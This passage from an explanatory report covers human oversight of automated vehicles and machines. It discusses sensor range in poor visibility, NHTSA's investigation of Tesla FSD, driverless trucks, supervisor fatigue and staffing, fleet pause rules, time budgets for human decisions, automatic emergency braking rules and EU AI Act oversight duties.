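Human drivers exceed these speeds every night. They usually avoid collisions, mostly because other vehicles have lights and reflectors visible from much further away, and because pedestrians are rare on fast roads. High beams also help, until the driver has to dip them for an oncoming vehicle. The safe speed therefore depends on which objects a vehicle has to stop for, and whoever sets its operating limits has to decide this before calculating D.

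Recognition distance also changes during a journey. Lee's method estimates the lidar's range about 14 times a second from the light that the fog reflects, and in test scenarios it predicted the distance of first detection with an average error of about 2 m. A system with such accurate estimates could lower its speed as the fog thickens. In fog as heavy as in Lee's recordings, a truck would have to slow to about 30 km/h, which is itself dangerous on a motorway, so leaving the road may be safest.

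### The time that longer range provides

At 105 km/h, a truck reaches an obstacle 300 m ahead in about 10 s. It needs the last 100 m on a dry road, or 185 m on a wet one, for its brakes to build up force and stop it, which leaves about 7 s to decide on a dry road and 4 s on a wet one. In 7 s, a person who is already watching can choose between braking and changing lanes, or overrule the system if it has mistaken a stopped car for a sign. If an obstacle emerges 10 m ahead, the truck reaches it in a third of a second, before the brakes can take effect.

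Longer sensing range gives an automated truck much more time to respond. In *The road never sleeps* (2025), Aurora said that seeing 450 m ahead gave its system a "nine-second head start", but did not explain the calculation. In slides for a California state commission, Aurora (2026) says that a new lidar with a range of 1,000 m gives "more than 34 seconds of planning horizon", which is how long a truck at 65 mph takes to cover that distance. On a dry road, the truck would have about 31 s before it had to brake, provided that the system recognised the object as soon as it detected it, which is doubtful at such distances.

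Aurora has launched a second generation of trucks with new hardware and plans to deploy them on its ten driverless routes across the southern US (AutoTechInsight, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks for 10 US Sun Belt routes*). InsideEVs (2026) gives the range of their lidar as half a mile (about 800 m) in direct sun or at night, a figure that also comes from the manufacturer. Lidar range depends heavily on an object's size and how much light it reflects, so neither 800 m nor 1,000 m is much use to an inspector until Aurora states what the object was and how often the system recognised it.

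A system can act on a distant detection before it recognises the object. Suppose a truck detects something in its lane at 450 m and cannot tell what it is. If it stays at 105 km/h, it has 12 s before it must brake on a dry road. If it slows to 80 km/h at a gentle 1 m/s², it has about 16 s and will need less room to stop. If the object turns out to be a plastic bag, the truck has lost a few seconds.

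For a given sensor range, a car must travel more slowly to give its driver more warning. Schoettle calculated that a car whose radar reached 250 m could travel at up to 75 km/h on a dry road and still give the driver 10 s of warning, with enough room left to stop. For 20 s of warning, the maximum speed was 40 km/h.

### Investigations of driving in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes, but a human driver must watch and intervene when necessary. It relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began to move away from radar in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated. In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

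The agency had identified nine crashes by 18 March 2026, when it closed this first phase. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency also learned from Tesla's responses of further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla judged that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The true number of crashes may be higher, since Tesla described gaps in its data that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

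NHTSA then opened a second phase, an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, and added six more crashes that may be related. The agency must complete the analysis before it can seek a recall, according to *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (Reuters, in Malay Mail, 2026). So far it has raised concerns about both the original and the updated software but has not concluded that either is defective.

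An alert just before impact leaves the driver no time to respond. Even with an earlier alert, the driver is a weak backup for cameras in fog, dust or glare, which affect eyes too. The car needs to warn the driver, or slow down, while the road ahead is still visible. Aurora claims that its trucks give more weight to radar in dust or fog, slow down and, if conditions become bad enough, pull over.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. It asked for FSD's maximum detection distance and maximum classification distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, to alert the driver and to disengage. With those figures, NHTSA could work out whether a driver has time to respond at a given speed. Any inspector could ask other vehicle makers the same questions.

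The circumstances of the nine crashes suggested to the agency that drivers may not have realised that FSD could no longer sense its surroundings properly, or that they had to avoid a collision themselves. The agency asked Tesla why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked whether Elon Musk's public statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" was accurate.

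Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still open in October 2026. It also reported that on the night of 13 October a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or established that poor visibility played any part.

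## Accounting for machines that run without rest

US law limits how long a truck driver may work, because tired drivers crash more often. A driverless truck needs no sleep, so it can keep going when a driver would have to stop. The limits still matter to whoever designs its oversight, because the people who supervise, inspect and repair the truck get as tired as drivers do.

### Driving-hours rules and fatigue

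Under the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*, a truck driver may drive for 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty, and must finish driving within 14 hours of coming on duty. After 8 hours of driving without a 30-minute interruption, the driver must take one. According to J. J. Keller's *§395.3 Maximum driving time for property-carrying vehicles* (2026), a driver must also stop driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 hours in 8 days if the company runs trucks every day. Taking 34 hours off resets the count. One driver can therefore cover little more than a third of a 168-hour week.

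FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) lets drivers extend their working window by up to two hours in adverse conditions such as bad weather. This spares them from rushing to finish in time, but it also permits the longest shifts when driving is hardest.

The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration has struggled to prove where the daily driving limit should lie. It had favoured 10 hours, but in 2011 it kept the limit at 11 because it was "unable to definitively demonstrate" the case for 10. The effect of the extra hour is hard to isolate because drivers in their eleventh hour have usually been awake for longer than those in their second, and those who felt worst may already have stopped. Blanco and colleagues (2011), at Virginia Tech, recorded about 100 truck drivers at work and counted crashes, near misses and similar events. The risk rose over the working day but did not differ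 significantly between the tenth and eleventh hours of driving. Other work, such as loading, added to the risk, and breaks reduced it.

Time of day appears to have a larger effect. In a study of car drivers in Auckland, Connor and colleagues (2002) estimated that the odds of a crash causing injury were 5.6 times as high between 2 and 5 a.m. as at other times. Few people drive at those hours, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 22.7. FMCSA's 2011 rule required the 34-hour restart to include two periods from 1 to 5 a.m., but Congress suspended this requirement in 2014 and it is no longer in force. The current limits on driving hours do not prevent truckers from driving at night.

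### Driverless trucks on US highways

Aurora's route between Fort Worth and Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, which takes nearly 17 hours to drive at an average of 60 mph. A lone driver also needs a 30-minute break and 10 hours off, which brings the trip to about 27 hours. A truck that never stopped would cut the trip time by 39%. Aurora (2026) claims that its system can cut transit times "nearly in half", which somewhat overstates the saving at that speed. Two drivers taking turns could also keep a truck moving almost continuously, but the haulier would have to pay both.

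Even without a driver who needs sleep, a truck may have to stop for bad weather or fuel. Aurora reports that bad weather constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, though it has since cleared the system to drive in rain, fog and heavy wind. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes tests of refuelling at truck stops and driving through weigh stations, both still under human supervision.

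Aurora's early driverless trucks each covered fewer miles per day than a human driver could. Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025) reported in October that Aurora had five driverless trucks in regular service, with an observer on board at a partner's request. The fleet had grown to 10 by December, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026), and Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) puts the total at more than 250,000 driverless miles by January. Those figures imply roughly 150,000 miles in three months, or between 160 and 330 miles per truck per day. A person driving for 11 hours at 60 mph covers 660 miles. Aurora was still testing routes and software, so these figures reflect an early deployment more than what the trucks could eventually do.

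In late October 2026, Aurora had just over 20 new trucks ready to join its fleet and expected to have 200 in operation by the end of the year, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. Unless many others were already in service, Aurora would have to add about 20 a week from then on to meet that target, a rate it did not expect to reach until early December. An inspector should therefore ask how many trucks are running rather than rely on the target.

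Kodiak AI, another US developer, runs driverless trucks for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico. Kodiak AI (2025) reported 10 trucks and just over 5,200 paid driverless hours by the end of September 2025. A year later the totals were 37 trucks and about 58,000 hours, according to *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), a summary of the company's safety report by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. If the fleet grew evenly, each truck averaged about 6 paid hours a day, which is far from continuous operation. Kodiak also plans to carry freight for IKEA on Interstate 45 with no one in the cab. It says it will not start this service until it completes its safety case, the documented argument that the trucks are safe enough. By a measure the company devised, the case was 93% ready in September (Kodiak AI, 2026) and 99% ready by the end of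 October.

The companies supplied all these figures for fleets, hours and miles. Independent records of incidents are more limited. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving an automated driving system, but not the miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports alone. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, complains that "mostly voluntary" federal reporting leaves the public uninformed. Even driving 250,000 miles without a crash would be almost no evidence about the risk of deaths, since large trucks in the US are involved in a fatal crash roughly once in 60 million miles.

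### Autonomous haul trucks in mines

Mines have run driverless trucks for much longer. The mining company Rio Tinto began using them in Western Australia in 2008, and the research firm GlobalData counted roughly 2,000 in surface mines worldwide in mid-2024. The number has grown since then. The Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia, China, began using 100 electric driverless trucks in 2025.

Trucks are easier to automate in a mine than on a highway because the mine's operator owns the roads, decides who may enter and can fit a transmitter to every vehicle with a driver. Staff in a control room assign routes, and satellite positioning guides the trucks along them.

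In 2017, Rio Tinto estimated that each of its autonomous trucks worked about 700 more hours a year than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less. The extra hours come to less than two a day because mines already ran their trucks day and night by changing drivers. Automation mainly removed the stops for breaks and shift changes. A highway truck with one driver stands idle for much longer, so automating it could add more working hours.

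Rio Tinto also said in 2017 that its autonomous trucks had caused no injuries since 2008, though this, like the productivity figures, was the company's own account. Accidents have happened at other companies' mines. Western Australia's mines department investigated a collision in August 2014 in which an autonomous truck turned across the path of a water cart with a driver in it. The truck detected the cart and braked, but too late. The cart's driver did not know which way the truck would turn, although the control system already had the route. The truck could run all night without tiring, but people still had to keep the road plan up to date and tell other drivers about it.

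In February 2019, one autonomous truck reversed into another at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine. Press reports linked the collision to a wireless network failure, while Fortescue denied that the autonomous system had failed. Whichever account is right, an inspector should treat the network as part of the safety system if every truck depends on it.

### Staffing a post all week

A full-time employee works about 40 hours a week, so covering one supervisor's post around the clock takes 168/40 = 4.2 people. If leave and sickness keep each person away for six weeks a year, the post needs 4.7 people. A 15-minute overlap at each of the week's 21 shift changes raises the number to 4.9. An operator that budgets for four people per post will have to fill the gaps with overtime from people who are already tired.

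A machine that runs all week spends a quarter of its time operating between midnight and 6 a.m. Folkard and Tucker (2003), in *Shift Work, Safety and Productivity*, pooled studies of industrial injuries and accidents and found that the risk was about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. The risk also rose over successive nights and was about 36% higher on the fourth night than on the first. Twelve-hour shifts carried about 27% more risk than eight-hour ones. The exact percentages may not apply to supervisors at screens, who are more likely to miss an alarm than to get hurt, but the findings still give designers good reason to limit runs of night shifts. Attention also falls during a single watch, even by day.

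FMCSA's driving limits apply to drivers, so an operator with driverless trucks needs its own limits for the people who supervise them, including a cap on overtime and a minimum rest between shifts. Twelve-hour shifts would cut handovers from 21 a week to 14, but supervisors would work longer hours.

Handovers are risky because the incoming supervisor knows only what the outgoing one passes on. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The leak and fires that followed killed 167 people. A supervisor taking over a fleet needs to know which vehicles have open faults, which roads are closed, what software each vehicle is running and which requests for help are still waiting. The operator should record this in a log that both supervisors read together, since a tired person at the end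 of a night shift will forget things.

### More hours and shared faults

A vehicle that runs for longer each day has more faults each day, even if it is no less reliable per hour. Suppose each truck in a fleet of 200 has a fault that needs a person's attention once every 50 hours of running. If the trucks run for 11 hours a day, staff have 44 faults to deal with each day. At 20 hours a day they have 80, and if the running is spread evenly over the day and night, about 20 of those come between midnight and 6 a.m. These figures are averages, and faults can arrive in surges.

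Large fleets also reveal rare faults quickly. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026. If each ran for 20 hours a day, the fleet would drive about 90,000 hours a day. A person who drives 2,500 hours a year would need 36 years to drive that much. A situation that most professional drivers would meet once in a career could therefore arise somewhere in the fleet every day.

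Vehicles running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas human drivers make different mistakes and one driver's fatigue does not spread to the rest. Waymo issued two recalls in November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. The other came after a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

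When vehicles share software, one update can correct a fault in all of them. Waymo finished updating the software for police directions on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall. Retraining thousands of drivers would take far longer. However, a faulty update can also reach every vehicle at once.

### Checks that a driver would have made

Drivers do a lot of inspection without thinking of it as a separate job. They feel a brake pulling to one side, hear a tyre coming apart and wipe a dirty windscreen. When nobody is in the cab, the operator has to assign each of these checks to a sensor or to a person at a depot.

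| Item | What a driver might notice | What the operator can schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Dirt or ice on the windscreen | Automatic cleaning on the road, and a test against a target at a known distance at each depot |
| Brakes | Pulling, a slow response or a burning smell | Inspection after a set number of hours, and an alert when the truck slows less than the system commanded |
| Tyres | Vibration, noise or a soft tyre | Continuous pressure and temperature readings, and a tread check at each depot |
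| Load | A leaning trailer or a loose strap | A check before departure, and further checks at planned stops |

Operators should also schedule inspections by hours or miles rather than by the calendar, because brakes and tyres wear with use. US rules require a full inspection of a truck at least once a year. A truck that runs for 20 hours a day runs for 7,300 hours in that time, nearly three times as many as one with a single driver working 2,500 hours.

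Some checks are designed for trucks with a person on board. A driver has to re-examine the load every 3 hours or 150 miles, whichever comes first, unless the trailer is sealed. That means at least six checks between Fort Worth and Phoenix. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, a body of North American inspectors, has written a procedure for driverless trucks in which trained staff inspect the truck before it leaves and at set intervals on the way.

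A truck driver must put warning triangles on the road after a breakdown. FMCSA has granted an exemption that lets driverless trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Aurora says it showed the beacons were likely to be at least as safe. The Truck Safety Coalition, a campaign group, called the exemption "regulatory malpractice" and objected that little information supported it. The beacons need electrical power, which a broken-down truck may have lost, so an inspector should ask what backup supply they have.

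Software changes need a schedule as well. Aurora issued four releases between April 2025 and February 2026, and the later ones added driving at night, in bad weather and on new routes. A supervisor who learned the system's limits in spring could be wrong about them by autumn. An operator can send each release to a few vehicles first, keep the previous version ready to restore, and brief each shift before the vehicles it supervises get the release.

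### When to pause the fleet

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes shows why a fleet needs a rule for restarting service as well as stopping it. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* described a recall in June 2026, after cars drove past signs closing the ramps. Waymo suspended freeway service and resumed it in the summer, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Three of its cars later entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, California, on separate occasions.

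Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported that the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too, but its cars kept operating on city streets. The closed-lane incidents had put roadworkers at risk, although Waymo said they had caused no collisions or injuries.

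An operator can set its threshold for pausing a fleet in advance. Suppose a fleet normally has an average of one minor incident of a certain kind per month. If the incidents are independent, three or more would occur by chance in only about one week in 560, so three in a week justify a pause while engineers look for a common cause. One incident should be enough to justify a pause if it could kill someone, such as driving into an active work zone.

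The rule for pausing a fleet should limit the pause to the conditions in which the fault occurs, if engineers can identify them, because an operator will be less reluctant to keep its vehicles off one type of road than to stop all its business. The supervisor on duty should have the authority to order the pause at 3 a.m. without waiting for a manager. Vehicles already on the road need somewhere safe to go, since 200 trucks stopping on hard shoulders at once would create a new hazard. Before the fleet restarts, the operator should test the repair in the situations that caused the pause, including variations that the engineers who wrote the repair have not seen.

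## Deciding which decisions a person has time to make

A designer can work out which decisions a person can make by comparing the time available for each one with the time they need to make it.

### The allocation procedure

The first step is to list every decision within the operating limits that could lead to harm. Each entry should be specific enough to time. "Dealing with pedestrians" is too broad, because choosing a speed near a school and braking for a child in the road have very different deadlines. Incident reports and records of past requests for help will add decisions the designers did not think of.

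The designer then estimates how much time a person has to make each decision, assuming the highest speed and shortest visibility that the operating limits allow. The person must decide early enough to leave the vehicle time to brake or steer before a collision.

The next step is to subtract the time a person needs:

time to spare = B − (notice + understand + decide + communicate + act)

A supervisor in a distant control room has to receive the request, look at the video and send an answer back within the time budget, B, whereas a supervisor in the driver's seat doesn't need to communicate with anyone.

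Average human response times are misleading here. Suppose a team answers requests in 12 s on average, with a median of 10 s, and one answer in 20 takes more than 27 s. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, about a quarter of the answers will come too late for a budget of 15 s, even though that is longer than the average. A designer should instead use a slow but realistic value, such as the time within which 95% of answers arrive. Ideally, this is measured with people who have already been at work for some hours, and for the whole chain at once. Adding up a slow value for every stage exaggerates the total, since few people are slow at every stage on the same occasion.

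The machine has to make any decision that can't wait for a person. A person can make the others on request, provided that the system can detect when it needs help, wait safely, and show the person enough to improve on its own choice. If someone could make a decision before the journey, it should be built in as a limit on the system. The designer also has to specify what the system does if nobody answers, and reassess who makes each decision whenever the speed, routes, software or staffing change.

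### Four decisions for one vehicle

The table applies this to a driverless car that travels at up to 50 km/h in a city and can ask for remote assistance. The car brakes at 7 m/s² in an emergency and 2 m/s² in ordinary traffic. The braking row assumes that a supervisor on board reacts in 2.5 s, the time US road engineers allow. The other human times, and the time budgets after the car has stopped, are assumptions that an operator should replace with measurements.

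| Decision | Time budget | Notice, understand, decide | Communicate, act | Time to spare | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake for a pedestrian 25 m ahead | 0.8 s | 1.5 s | 1 s | −1.7 s | Machine |
| Lane blocked 120 m ahead, car moving | 5 s | 25 s | 5 s | −25 s | Machine, which stops the car |
| Lane blocked, car stopped | 2 min | 25 s | 5 s | 90 s | Person on request |
| Unclear signal 60 m ahead, car moving | 0.9 s | 35 s | 5 s | −39 s | Machine, which stops at the line |
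| Unclear signal, car stopped | 1 min | 35 s | 5 s | 20 s | Person on request |
| Whether to operate in a storm forecast an hour ahead | 60 min | 15 min | 30 min | 15 min | Limit set beforehand |

The blocked lane and the unclear signal each have two rows because the time available for a decision changes once the car stops. A car approaching a parked lorry has about 5 s before it must start slowing, which is too short for a remote assistant to respond. Once the car has stopped behind the lorry, the assistant can check that the lorry is unloading rather than queuing and give permission to pass. The car must still choose the gap in oncoming traffic, because a gap can close before the assistant's answer arrives.

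A car that stops for an unclear signal may be stopping at a green light, so it should brake gently enough for the driver behind to respond. The 20 s to spare at the line can also disappear if many cars request help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many confirmation requests at dark signals that answers were delayed, and some cars blocked the road. A fixed rule, such as treating a dark signal as an all-way stop, would leave people fewer questions to answer.

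A dispatcher has time to decide whether to stop service for the storm but, with customers waiting, is under pressure to keep the cars running. Managers can set limits for wind, rain and visibility months earlier, without that pressure. The dispatcher should be free to stop service sooner, but not to keep cars running outside those limits. If the storm arrives earlier than forecast, the car has to detect the poor visibility itself, slow down and find somewhere safe to stop.

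Liu and Xu divide decisions by risk instead. They would let AI handle low-risk tasks alone and propose decisions under human supervision at moderate risk. For high-risk operations, such as controlling surgical robots, AI would only support a person who makes the final choice. Braking for a pedestrian is a high-risk decision, so this rule would give it to a person who needs 1.7 s more than the situation allows. Risk is a good guide to how thoroughly to test the machine and how strictly to limit it, but not to whether a person has time to decide.

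### When automatic emergency braking should act

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) lets the machine control braking in the last second before a collision, even in cars that people drive. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a 2024 US rule, uses the term for a system that warns the driver of an imminent collision, brakes if the driver does not, and adds force if the driver brakes too weakly.

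The designer has to choose how late the system can leave it. To stop just short of a stationary car, it must begin full braking when the time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, is

T = v/2a

To stop in time at 7 m/s², a car must start braking 0.8 s before the collision would otherwise happen if it is travelling at 40 km/h, 1.6 s before at 80 km/h and 2.0 s before at 100 km/h, plus a little for the brakes to build up force. A driver who takes 1.5 s to respond would therefore need a warning 3.1 s ahead at 80 km/h. Many drivers are about to brake or change lanes at that point anyway, so a warning early enough for a slow driver will often be unnecessary.

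A driver can sometimes wait longer to swerve than to brake. Moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 s at any speed, ignoring the time needed to turn the wheel. Above roughly 45 km/h, a system designed to avoid all contact therefore has to brake while a skilled driver could still steer round the obstacle. Honda and Nissan objected to the US rule on these grounds, because it allows no contact in its tests. NHTSA replied that swerving works only if there is space in the next lane and the driver can control the car at that speed. The rule lets manufacturers decide what the system does when the driver steers.

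Mitsubishi suggested allowing contact at up to about 10 km/h, which is unlikely to injure anyone in the car ahead. At 80 km/h, this would let the system brake only about 0.03 s later, too little to reduce false alarms much. The allowance would be more useful as a margin for small differences between test runs.

### False braking and the driver's override

If p is the probability that a collision is imminent, C is the harm that braking would prevent and F is the harm from a needless stop, such as a rear-end crash, braking is worthwhile when

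p > F/(C + F)

If C is 50 times F, the car should brake at any probability above about 2%. But most of the time there is nothing to brake for, so even a very low error rate adds up. A car that runs for 300 hours a year and checks the road ten times a second makes about 11 million checks. If it made one independent error per million checks, it would brake falsely about 11 times a year.

The US rule includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two stationary cars in the lanes on either side. The system may add no more than 0.25 g of braking, about 2.5 m/s², to whatever the driver applies. Suppliers objected that a manufacturer could program a car to pass these particular tests. NHTSA kept them as a minimum and acknowledged that they are far from comprehensive, so an inspector should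 also ask how often the system has braked falsely on public roads.

Truckers have told regulators that the shadow of an overpass or guardrails on a curve have set off false braking, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* (2026). A federal investigation of certain Freightliner trucks began in May 2023 with 18 complaints and remains open. In some of those incidents, the truck came to a complete stop in its lane.

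A driver might want to switch automatic emergency braking (AEB) off before a journey or override it while it is braking. The US rule bans a control whose only purpose is to switch the system off, except in police vehicles, which may need to hit a suspect's car deliberately. Manufacturers can make the system switch itself off when automatic braking would be unsafe or its sensors would be blocked, for instance with an unbraked trailer or a snowplough attached, but the car must then show a warning light. UN Regulation No. 152, which applies in Europe, permits an off switch if using it takes at least two deliberate actions and the system comes back on at the next start. It also requires a way to interrupt the braking, such as pressing the accelerator hard.

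An override lets an attentive driver correct a false alarm, but a panicking driver may trigger it by pressing the wrong pedal. A designer can reduce this danger by requiring an action that people seldom take by accident and by recording every override for later review.

### Measured benefits and the US requirement

There is strong evidence that automatic emergency braking prevents cars from hitting the car ahead. The US regulator, NHTSA, cites estimates from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, that it cuts these crashes by 50% and crashes with pedestrians by 25 to 27%. PARTS (2025), a partnership in which carmakers pool their data with NHTSA, found a similar 49% reduction for crashes with the car ahead but only 9% for frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. The Institute's pedestrian study (Cicchino, 2022) found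 no reduction on unlit roads at night, which is a serious gap because 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

These figures come mostly from systems less capable than the US rule requires. Under the rule, AEB must work at up to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and 73 km/h for pedestrians, and the tests include pedestrians in the dark. The car must avoid contact in every test run, including runs at up to 80 km/h with no help from the driver and up to 100 km/h when the driver also brakes. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen about 24,000 injuries a year, at a cost of $354 million.

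Carmakers disputed that this was achievable, and their trade association asked a court to overturn the rule. They called the requirement to avoid vehicles ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) unrealistic (Shepardson, 2025, *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates*). In April, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) said that the litigation and other government action had left manufacturers "in limbo".

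The test results give both sides some support, because the best systems performed well but most fell short. NHTSA tested six cars from the 2023 model year, and one avoided the vehicle ahead at least once in every condition, though it passed the hardest condition in only two of five runs. In the Institute's ratings of 2023 models, 33 of 194 systems avoided the pedestrian dummy in every daytime test, and 12 of 114 did so in every night-time test.

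On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline of its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. It said that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Despite its title, the agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes a proposal that is open for public comment, so the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule. In its notice, quoted by Land Line, the agency worried that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles in time.

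Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the postponement of automatic emergency braking (AEB) requirements "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group found the decision especially hard to understand when the government was speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. Nearly all new cars already have some form of AEB, so the delay mainly affects how well it must perform.

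### Bainbridge's argument and levels of automation

When machines make the decisions they can make faster, people are left with the rest. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that these are often the tasks people are least prepared for. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Operators who rarely control the process lose the skill to do so, and handling a failure is likely to take more skill than normal operation. They also lack up-to-date knowledge of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who takes over after an alarm doesn't have that time.

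Bainbridge also argued that if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can verify each decision in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. For failures too fast for any person to handle, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

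Research on levels of automation offers a partial answer, since designers can choose how much of a task to automate and which parts. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A control room could automate the first two almost completely and leave the choice of action to an operator, who would keep practising that skill. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted that the machine should also choose the action when the operator has no time to respond.

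Baum and Laux point out that the step from approval (level 5) to veto (level 6) matters more than this scale suggests, because if the supervisor is distracted, a level 5 system waits while a level 6 system goes ahead. A designer should choose between them by asking whether waiting or acting would do more harm.

Experiments support part of Bainbridge's argument. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 studies and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people worse at coping when it failed. This loss was most likely when the automation chose actions rather than only analysing information. But many such experiments use simplified tasks, and when Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator, they did not find the same trade-off. An inspector therefore can't infer from the level of automation alone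 how well people will cope with a failure, and should ask to see trials in which the automation fails without warning.

Automatic emergency braking largely avoids Bainbridge's problem in a car that somebody is driving, because the driver keeps practising and the system acts for only a second or two. In a car that drives itself for hours, the person gets out of practice and loses track of what is happening around the car. If a person doesn't have time to make a decision, keeping them as the backup does not make the system safer.

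### Slowing machines to human speed

One response to the difference in speed is to make the machine wait for a person. This works if nothing gets worse in the meantime. A car parked at a depot can wait for someone to approve its departure, and a software update can wait for a review. Baum and Laux describe decisions that a system holds until someone reviews them in a batch. The delay lets the reviewer prevent a bad decision rather than only learn from it.

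Waiting before emergency braking causes the harm that the braking is meant to prevent. In the earlier example of an object 25 m ahead, a machine that waited as long as a surprised driver takes to react would hit the object instead of stopping short of it. Uber's test car in Tempe lost a second because it was designed to wait before emergency braking.

Often only one of two opposite actions can safely wait for a person's decision. A driverless car can stop at once and then wait for permission to move again, so that a false alarm delays passengers by half a minute and a mistaken restart is less likely. This suits a city street, but a car waiting on a level crossing or in a motorway lane is in danger, so it needs authority to move clear without waiting for an answer.

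Another way to gain time is to slow the vehicle without changing how it responds. At 30 km/h, the time available to begin braking for a pedestrian 25 m ahead rises from 0.8 s to 2.4 s, almost the 2.5 s that road engineers allow for a driver who reacts slowly. A supervisor would still have to watch the road constantly, while a machine responding in 0.3 s would stop within about 8 m. The lower speed is worthwhile near a school, but the machine should still do the braking.

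### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and avoid trusting it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

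Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. Baum and Laux contrast it with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Many people read Article 22 as requiring a person to take part in the decision, whereas Article 14 requires someone outside the process who can correct it. A stop button alone would be poor evidence of compliance if the harm is done before anyone can press it. The provider would do better to show which decisions leave time for a person to intervene and what limits apply to the rest.

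Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include safety components in the management of road traffic and electricity supply. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

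Article 14 mostly doesn't apply to vehicles. The Act lists cars, aircraft and trains among the products it doesn't regulate directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the laws for those products. A driverless car therefore has to meet the EU's vehicle approval rules, and a car that hands control back to its driver has to meet UN rules on takeover. Article 14 can still apply to software that manages traffic signals.

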